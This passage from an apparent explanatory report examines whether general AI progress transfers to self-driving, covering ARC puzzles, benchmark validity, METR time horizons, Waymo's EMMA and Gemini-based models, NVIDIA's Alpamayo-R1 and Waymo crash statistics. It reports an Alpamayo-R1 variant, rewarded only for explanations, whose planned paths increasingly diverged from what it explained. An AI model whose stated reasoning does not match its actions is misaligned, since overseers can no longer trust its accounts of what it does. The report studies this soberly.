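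But developers can also train models on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC. Opus 5 did very well on a Witness game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, says this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, though it doesn't show what Anthropic did.

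Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), however, reported that models struggled on a benchmark it introduced in July, which uses a complex board game to test whether they learn from experience. A model that quickly works out the rules of a small puzzle may therefore still improve little over repeated attempts at a larger game.

### Right answers for unintended reasons

A model can also solve an ARC puzzle without using the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues in Mitchell's group tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), whose title uses the same distinction as Brooks. They gave three models 480 simple puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The models had to write down the rule as well as produce the grid, and the researchers judged whether each rule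 matched the intended idea.

When o3 received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, it got 77 per cent right, while people who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73 per cent. But in a run where o3 could also use programming tools, it gave an unintended or wrong rule with about 27 per cent of its correct answers, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

In one puzzle, where arbitrary numbers stood for colours, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common numbers, sorted them and picked the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it might have given the wrong one if the researchers had numbered the colours differently.

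Most of o3's correct answers did not have this problem, and an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people saw pictures instead of numbers and the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. The written rules do seem informative about the models, since the models' answers followed them in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

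The models did much worse with pictures. Even with programming tools, o3 produced only 29 per cent of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. In some cases o3 found the rule but could not produce the right grid, so someone who looked only at the score would have underestimated what it understood and misjudged which part needed work.

Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may use the intended rules more often. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles of the same sort, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. A model that relies on an accidental pattern may get one grid right but is less likely to get all ten.

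The best model tested got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. When a puzzle counted as solved only if a model got all ten grids right, every model solved fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If each grid had been an independent attempt with a 63.5 per cent chance of success, a model would have solved all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. The models therefore seem to have found reliable rules for some puzzles, but far fewer than the average score suggests. The study covered only models that anyone can download, so it doesn't show how Astra or Opus 5 would do.

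Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to cluster even when their rules were quite different, which is some evidence of real abstraction. But the clusters mostly followed these operations rather than the broader concepts in the puzzles' names, such as "inside and outside". A puzzle can therefore measure a useful ability other than the one its designers intended.

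### How well benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale measures weight reliably but would have poor construct validity as a test of fitness. If a test called "reasoning" mostly measures memory, a high correlation with another such test may only show that both measure memory.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to (construct validity), and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without such tests or estimates,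 a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 31 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

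Reused test questions are another problem, because a model may have seen them during training. If two developers train on the same old exams, their models can improve on many tests at once without becoming much better at unfamiliar work. This would strengthen the general factor in the data researchers use to look for it.

When two reviewers examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and a missing validity check doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. But the review is still a good reason to ask for evidence, beyond a benchmark's name, that its score measures general ability. The driving tests had the same weakness, since a model without cameras could get an excellent score for planning.

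### Driving on the same scale as programming

None of the tests behind the general factor measured driving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put a driving system on the same scale as software and other work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon has about a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

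For software, METR gives models tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to their successes and failures. For driving, it used the average distance Tesla's driver-assistance system travelled between disengagements. It converted that distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

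If disengagements happen at a constant average rate, once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is:

P(t) = e^(−t/k)

Setting this to one half gives t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Suppose a car drives 100 miles between disengagements, 50 in cities and 50 on highways. The city miles take 100 minutes and the highway miles 50, so k is 150 minutes and the time horizon is about 104 minutes.

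A 50 per cent horizon is a very low standard for a driverless car. In the same example, the car can drive for only about a minute and a half before its chance of avoiding a disengagement falls below 99 per cent.

METR found that the horizon for Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, while those for software, mathematics and scientific questions doubled every two to six months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows to eight times its length, while one that doubles every four months grows to more than 30,000 times its length. Anyone who had used progress in software to predict Tesla's progress would therefore have been far too optimistic.

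Still, driving was improving exponentially, and METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing. Its January 2026 update gives a doubling time for software of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, and of 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes similar exponential trends across fields, but at very different levels.

Models were also weak at using a computer through its screen. Their time horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, although they grew about as fast. In one sample of failures, more than 75 per cent involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had made a good plan. METR also points out that programs were superhuman at chess by 1997 but did not beat the best Go players until 2016, almost twenty years later.

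The Tesla figures are weak evidence. They come from a website that combines surveys with data from two third-party apps, so the drivers are not a random sample. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make it look better than it is. If they use it on more difficult roads as it improves, the data will also understate its progress. METR left out software versions with few miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight, but neither step fixes these problems.

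Karpathy's recollection of his time at Tesla suggests a much shorter doubling time of six to nine months. He was describing an earlier period from memory, so his estimate doesn't refute METR's, but the gap shows how uncertain the rate is.

METR says that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla in driving, but that Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The driving trend therefore follows one company's product, while the software trend follows the best model available at each date. A fair comparison could show faster or slower progress in driving.

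The comparison also used different systems, since the models that wrote the software did not drive the Teslas. METR's results can therefore show that the two fields improved at different rates, but not whether a system that is better at programming is also better at driving.

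## 2023 to 2026: what general models have added to driving

Building a general model into a driving system is a more direct test than METR's of whether general AI helps with driving. Engineers usually choose a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. In 2023, researchers were already asking language models to write driving plans as text, and the plans did fairly well in open-loop tests, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

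Self-driving developers can borrow methods from general AI, such as training one large network on huge amounts of data. They can also borrow a trained model and what it has learned about the world. Waymo borrowed only methods for its scaling study, since it trained the models on driving data. If most of the gains in driving come from methods, better chatbots won't by themselves improve self-driving cars.

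### A path written as text

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model built from a small, already trained version of Google's Gemini. The model takes images from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions as text. It outputs the car's planned positions as a list of coordinates in metres. One output begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01", which puts the car 83 centimetres ahead at the first moment and 1.72 metres ahead at the next. Other software turns the list into steering and acceleration.

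To measure what Gemini's knowledge adds, the researchers trained the same network on nuScenes, starting from either random weights or Gemini's weights. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| EMMA, starting from random values | 0.37 m |
| A small model with no cameras, as other researchers reproduced it | 0.35 m |
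| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 m |
| EMMA, with extra training on Waymo's own recordings | 0.29 m |

Starting EMMA from Gemini instead of random values reduced its error by five centimetres, or about 14 per cent. Because nothing else changed, this is unusually clear evidence that general knowledge transfers to a driving test. But a model without cameras can do well on the same test, and it beat the version of EMMA that started from random values.

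Waymo also trained EMMA to explain its plans by listing the objects that matter, what each is doing, and a decision such as "keep speed, then brake". This improved planning by 6.7 per cent on Waymo's recordings. Describing the weather and the road did not improve it further.

EMMA planned about as well when it wrote the path before the explanation, so the benefit seems to come from training on explanations rather than from writing them first. A car short of time could write only the path.

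Training EMMA to locate objects and lanes as well as plan improved its planning by 1.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the gain could easily be chance. Training it to plan and find lanes as well as detect objects improved its object detection by 5.5 per cent. In this model, at least, combining the tasks helped with the narrow task of detecting objects more clearly than it helped with driving.

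### Large models that train small ones

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how a general model contributes to the company's taxi software. Waymo's foundation model has two parts. One reacts quickly and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then adapted with its own driving data. Both send their output to another network, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

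The full model is too big to run in a car in real time, so Waymo uses a technique called distillation to train a smaller one for the car. The large "teacher" model produces examples of good driving in many situations, and the smaller "student" model learns to reproduce its outputs.

Waymo uses the example of a vehicle on fire to show what Gemini adds. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so software that looks only for obstacles might drive past. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar role for the model when a police officer directs traffic by hand.

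Waymo presents this as the design of its working system, whereas EMMA is research. Neither account includes a comparison of crashes or requests for remote help with and without the Gemini-trained part, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributes. Waymo's driverless service began years before Gemini existed, so Gemini wasn't necessary to start one.

### Generated worlds for practice

General models can also help without driving. On 6 February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes people can move through. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

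Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images. Its engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, by moving the road users and traffic lights, or by steering the simulated car on a new route. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded street tend to fail when the car takes a very different route, because the recording lacks the necessary views. Engineers can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo would have detected.

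An engineer can now use a text prompt to simulate a fallen wire instead of waiting for a car to encounter one, which addresses the weakness of road testing that Koopman described. But someone still has to think of testing for a wire, and the simulated sensor readings have to be right, which is hard to check for an object the fleet has never encountered. If real wires barely show up on lidar but generated ones show up clearly, a car could pass the simulation and then hit a real one.

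Waymo says it uses the simulator to prepare its cars for rare events, but its announcement reports no measured improvement in driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the technology will help it expand to more places.

### Reasoning in words before steering

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation and then plans a path. At roadworks, for example, it might write that it is moving to the right to avoid the barriers. A separate component turns the camera images and the explanation into a path of 64 points covering about six seconds of driving. NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model it had trained on questions about the physical world.

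The researchers compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that planned without explanations. They used 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each:

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% (± 3) | 11% (± 2) |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% (± 3) | 3% (± 2) |
| Distance between events | 0.38 km (± 0.04) | 0.50 km (± 0.08) |
| The same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km (± 0.11) | 0.87 km (± 0.18) |

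The car left the road less often, but close encounters fell by less than one scene in 75, and the at-fault distance barely changed. The other traffic followed its recorded paths regardless of what the car did, and the researchers excluded any event in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded route. The exclusion avoids blaming the car for glitches in the simulated images, but it may hide some of the car's worst mistakes.

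A further experiment shows that a model can get better at explaining without getting better at acting on its explanations. When the researchers rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, another AI model's average grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which its path matched its explanation fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85 per cent, and also rewarding safety cut close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent.

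NVIDIA also tried Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle on city streets, where it drove without human intervention. The paper gives no mileage for these drives, so they show that the model can drive on city streets but provide almost no evidence of how reliably it does so.

### Answering questions without the picture

A vision-language model's explanation has to depend on what is in front of the car if it is going to guide the car. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of about 20,500 questions and answers on driving scenes. They gave 12 models clear images, images with 15 kinds of degradation such as fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

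One group of questions was about how an object was moving and offered three answers, so guessing would get about 33 per cent right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Who answered | With clear images | With black images |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0 | 56.5 |
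| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0 | 23.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without the picture as with it. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, and models could use these to guess. A car near the middle of the front camera's view, for example, is probably going straight ahead. The same kind of shortcut let a model without cameras score well on nuScenes.

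The larger Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT did much worse on black images, so they must have been getting some information from the pictures, but neither came close to human accuracy on clear images. Damaging the images noticeably reduced the humans' accuracy but hardly changed that of most of the models. This stability shouldn't be counted as robustness in a driver, because it suggests that those models were making little use of the images.

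When the question mentioned the damage, many models answered less often, and some replied that they couldn't tell from the image. So they could sometimes detect that an image was useless, but they rarely reported it unprompted. A car that relies on remote assistants needs software that reports such problems without being asked.

Xie and colleagues mostly kept questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single image, which should have favoured GPT-4o. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how today's best models would do.

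### Today's models in a Toyota Corolla

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four recent general models on driving a real car around a course of cones in a car park. Each model received images from the car's camera and set the steering and speed. The car could keep moving while the model was generating its answer, so a slow answer could take the car off course. Each model had up to three attempts and could use information from its earlier ones.

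GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. No other attempt by Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 got past halfway. Two of the four models improved substantially with practice. Whether a model agreed to drive depended partly on how the researchers described the task and on the format of the information it received.

It's remarkable that a general-purpose model can do this at all. EMMA and Alpamayo-R1 both needed large amounts of driving data, while Astra needed a conversation and a second try. But the course had no traffic, the car moved slowly, and one completed lap is very little evidence of how often Astra would fail.

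The result fits the idea that better general models drive better, since Astra also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. However, two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time by chance. Models from different companies also ran in different software, and the ARC results show that this can make a large difference.

### What limits the transfer

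Reaction time is the most obvious problem. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time. Hwang and colleagues built a faster version of EMMA by leaving out the explanations and shortening the paths, among other changes, but it still produced only three plans a second. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost 15 feet between those plans.

Alpamayo-R1 is much faster. It produces a plan in 99 milliseconds, during which the car travels about four feet. Writing an explanation of about 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce, takes 70 of those milliseconds. NVIDIA measured this on a powerful workstation graphics card, and speed depends on the computer as well as the model. A company can fit a better computer, but it has to pay for one in every car and supply it with power and cooling.

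Spatial precision is a separate problem, because a language model can write "11.58 metres" without having measured anything to the centimetre. EMMA uses no lidar or radar and considers at most four frames of video, which makes it harder to judge distances or follow slow changes. In one failure, it missed a distant oncoming vehicle in one frame while planning to move left, then detected it in the next.

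Components built for driving can help here. When NVIDIA switched from a model that wrote its path as tokens to one that used a dedicated path generator, the distance between at-fault events in simulation rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. The share of paths with comfortable acceleration rose from 44 to 97 per cent. The gain in at-fault distance was clearly larger than any gain from reasoning, although the two tests were not identical.

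Reliability is harder to fix, because a general model comes with no guarantee about how often it will be wrong. Suppose a model checks the road once a second and wrongly reports a hazard in one check out of 10,000. That would be an excellent score on most benchmarks, but each car would have a false alarm about every three hours. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have 3,600 false alarms daily, and if they braked hard each time, the model would have made them more dangerous.

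Waymo deals with this by using the model only for hints, while faster components do the driving and a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The check should catch a path that leads into a wall, but it's less likely to catch a misunderstanding that produces a legal path, such as waiting when an officer is waving the car forward.

Other companies are trying to do without some of this structure. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than almost anyone, but it also has a commercial interest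 in rules that reward experience. Axios says Waymo's position doesn't settle whether better AI could provide a faster route.

### Whether broad knowledge helps with strange scenes

The best argument for general models is that their training data covers more of the world than any car has encountered. Waymo's fleet may never have recorded a mattress on a motorway, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of mattresses. A model trained on them is better placed to recognise one on the road, even if its driving data contains none.

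EMMA planned to change lanes around a ladder on a freeway and to slow down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. Its developers chose these examples, so the examples show what EMMA can do but not how often it does it.

In Alpamayo-R1, reasoning reduced the model's planning error by about 5 per cent in ordinary scenes when the model knew the route, and by about 12 per cent in difficult ones. The larger gain in difficult scenes fits the idea that reasoning helps with unfamiliar situations. But the researchers scored the best of six paths that the model proposed, while a car has to choose one. The versions with and without reasoning also started from the same general model, so the comparison shows that reasoning helps but doesn't test whether general knowledge does.

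NVIDIA tried language models of different sizes, and the planning error was 11 per cent lower with the largest than with the smallest. Increasing the driving data from 100,000 to two million video segments reduced the error by 14 per cent. A bigger general model may therefore help, but more driving data also helps.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports clear benefits from language in closed-loop tests. Its main example is SimLingo, a model that learns to match language instructions with the car's movements and scored 85.94 on Bench2Drive. This closed-loop score is better evidence than an open-loop score, but it doesn't by itself show how much language contributed to the result.

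### A test of whether general progress speeds up driving

A company could test whether better general models improve driving by changing only the model and keeping the car, sensors, driving data and routes the same. It could first test a network trained from random initial values, as Hwang and colleagues did, and then several generations of Gemini or a similar model. It would compare requests for remote help or close calls per mile, because crashes are too rare to give a quick answer.

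If cars with any version of Gemini failed less often than cars without it, that would show that general knowledge helps with driving. Failures would have to keep falling with each new generation of Gemini to show that general *progress* speeds up the development of self-driving cars. Rough knowledge of what a ladder is might provide most of the benefit, and a model that can also prove theorems might add very little.

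Nobody appears to have published this comparison for cars on public roads. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) offers a cheaper version of the method, with tests that range from driving questions to control of a simulated car. It gives every model the same simulator, view and stopping rules, so a researcher could check whether newer models are better at driving as well as at answering questions about it. Waymo is best placed to try the comparison on public roads, because it has access to Gemini, a large fleet and records of its cars' requests for help.

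## 2018 to 2026: what driverless cars did on public roads

Waymo's crash reports show how often its cars crash, but not how much Gemini contributes to them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company. That is just under the 275 million miles that RAND calculated driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. By then, Uber, Argo and Cruise had given up building driverless taxis.

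### Three companies that stopped

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

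Argo had no comparable crash, but it closed in October 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Ford had promised a car with no steering wheel by 2021, but now said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

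*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, but that such crashes may not be representative. The study counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person might have reported to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, it couldn't calculate whether its cars crashed more often than human drivers.

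### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. More than four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles were driven after 2024.

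Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Rides doubled about every five months, and eWeek noted that at this rate the company could reach a million a week by early 2026. In mid-2026, NetChoice, a trade association, reported more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 US cities. Growth was still very fast, but extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted at least twice as many rides.

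Waymo's competitors include Amazon's Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle it designed as a taxi, and Baidu's Apollo Go, which runs driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Waymo publishes much more safety data than its American rivals, so most of the evidence on whether driverless taxis are safe is about Waymo.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

The table shows Waymo's crash rates to June 2026 and its estimates of the rates for human drivers in the same places. It includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

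| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

To calculate the human rates, Waymo's researchers start with police reports and traffic counts from the counties where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

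They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is one per 100 miles. Crashes in American police data involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

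The researchers also adjust for where the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. They average three crashes per million miles. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, it should be compared with a human rate of five.

Finally, the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, that rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 per cent. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it can't explain Waymo's lead on those measures.

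Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. At the human rate, its cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. They would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, but were in 88. Those 88 are almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid many collisions at junctions by never running a red light, but it has less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

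The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. This is appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo is better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. To account for the age of the cars, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo. No similar comparison exists for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

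### What the insurers' institute found

The IIHS study is useful because Teoh and colleagues don't work for Waymo and dealt with unreported crashes differently. Driverless car companies had to tell NHTSA about incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which few human drivers would report. Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless incidents that a person wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing.

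They started with 1,692 reports from several companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree. Including the doubtful cases, 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos.

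These 64 crashes took place over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, at 3.60 against 3.48. But Waymo's rate was based on only two crashes, and with one fewer, it would have been about half the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own data showed 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

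Several of the other results are also based on very few crashes. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, which put Waymo's rate 19 per cent above the human rate, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 per cent below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's own figure of 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists is better evidence, because it covers more than five times the distance.

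The injury figure also needs some caution, because about half the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags deploy even when nobody is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, since empty seats can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35 per cent lower than human drivers', and suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may be the reason. The data on human drivers support this explanation. Injury crashes were 53 per cent of the crashes that police recorded in San Francisco, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, so either San Francisco's crashes are much more harmful or many of its minor ones are never reported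 to the police.

Comparing the two human benchmarks for injury crashes shows where Waymo's figures depend most on its method. The third column raises the IIHS rate to account for unreported crashes, as Waymo does. All rates are per million miles.

| City | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate, raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
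| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo's approach makes sense, but it increases the measured gap in San Francisco, where Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent below its own benchmark and about 64 per cent below the adjusted IIHS one. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either comparison, but the size of its lead is less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

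### Why deaths are still uncertain

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives "hype". Waymo was then providing about 50,000 rides a week. Assuming about five miles a ride, he calculated that at that rate Waymo would need roughly 20 years without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

Waymo now provides ten times as many rides, which has shortened that timetable considerably. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* counts two fatal Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone inside a Waymo. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

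It might seem fair to leave such a crash out, but the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would expect m = 4.85 fatal crashes in 220 million miles. The chance that it would have two or fewer is:

P = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

Waymo's record is better than the human average, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 14 per cent chance of doing this well.

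With two fatal crashes, a fleet would need about 285 million miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Waymo could pass that distance soon, but the result would depend heavily on the benchmark. At the rate Koopman uses, about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would need about 630 million miles. The IIHS rate is better matched to Waymo's cities and leaves out freeways, but about a fifth of its human crashes were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's crashes were.

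Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few crashes.

Safer human drivers are a much tougher comparison for Waymo. City Journal describes a report by the advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program, which found that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. Waymo had three in 220 million miles and the New York cars had 16 in 1.75 billion, so Waymo's rate was about 1.5 times theirs. With one fewer Waymo crash, the two rates would have been almost the same, and the report's confidence intervals overlap. Injury crashes of any kind are far more common, and Waymo had 0.71 of them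 per million miles, compared with 2.15 for the New York cars.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the question remains open. The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, goes through the possible measures and points out that many of their flaws bias the comparison against Waymo. The Argument is right about injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most, but it is still unknown whether robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers, or whether driverless taxis from companies that don't publish their mileage are safer.

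### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates are averages over many separate trips, so they show little about what happens when a whole fleet fails together. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help at once that the remote workers couldn't keep up.

If each of 1,000 cars asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, eight or nine workers would be busy on average. If a power cut made each car ask every two minutes, the company would need 250 workers. With a team of 20, it could have an excellent record for years, and its cars could still block streets across a city on the first evening of a power cut. Human drivers don't all depend on the same small team, so their mistakes are less likely to happen together.

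A car can also break an important rule without hitting anyone. When Waymos kept illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to stop driving during school-bus hours until it fixed the problem. Waymo declined, according to Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The company told a local television station that its cars injured pedestrians in one-twelfth as many crashes as human drivers did.

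That comparison is relevant to whether Waymo should operate in Austin at all, but it doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses. Most illegal passes don't injure a child, so a fleet could illegally pass hundreds of buses before its injury rate changed. A better comparison would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymos and human drivers pass. If Waymos passed a larger share, children would be safer with fewer Waymos on the road when school buses are running, even if the cars were safer than human drivers the rest of the day.

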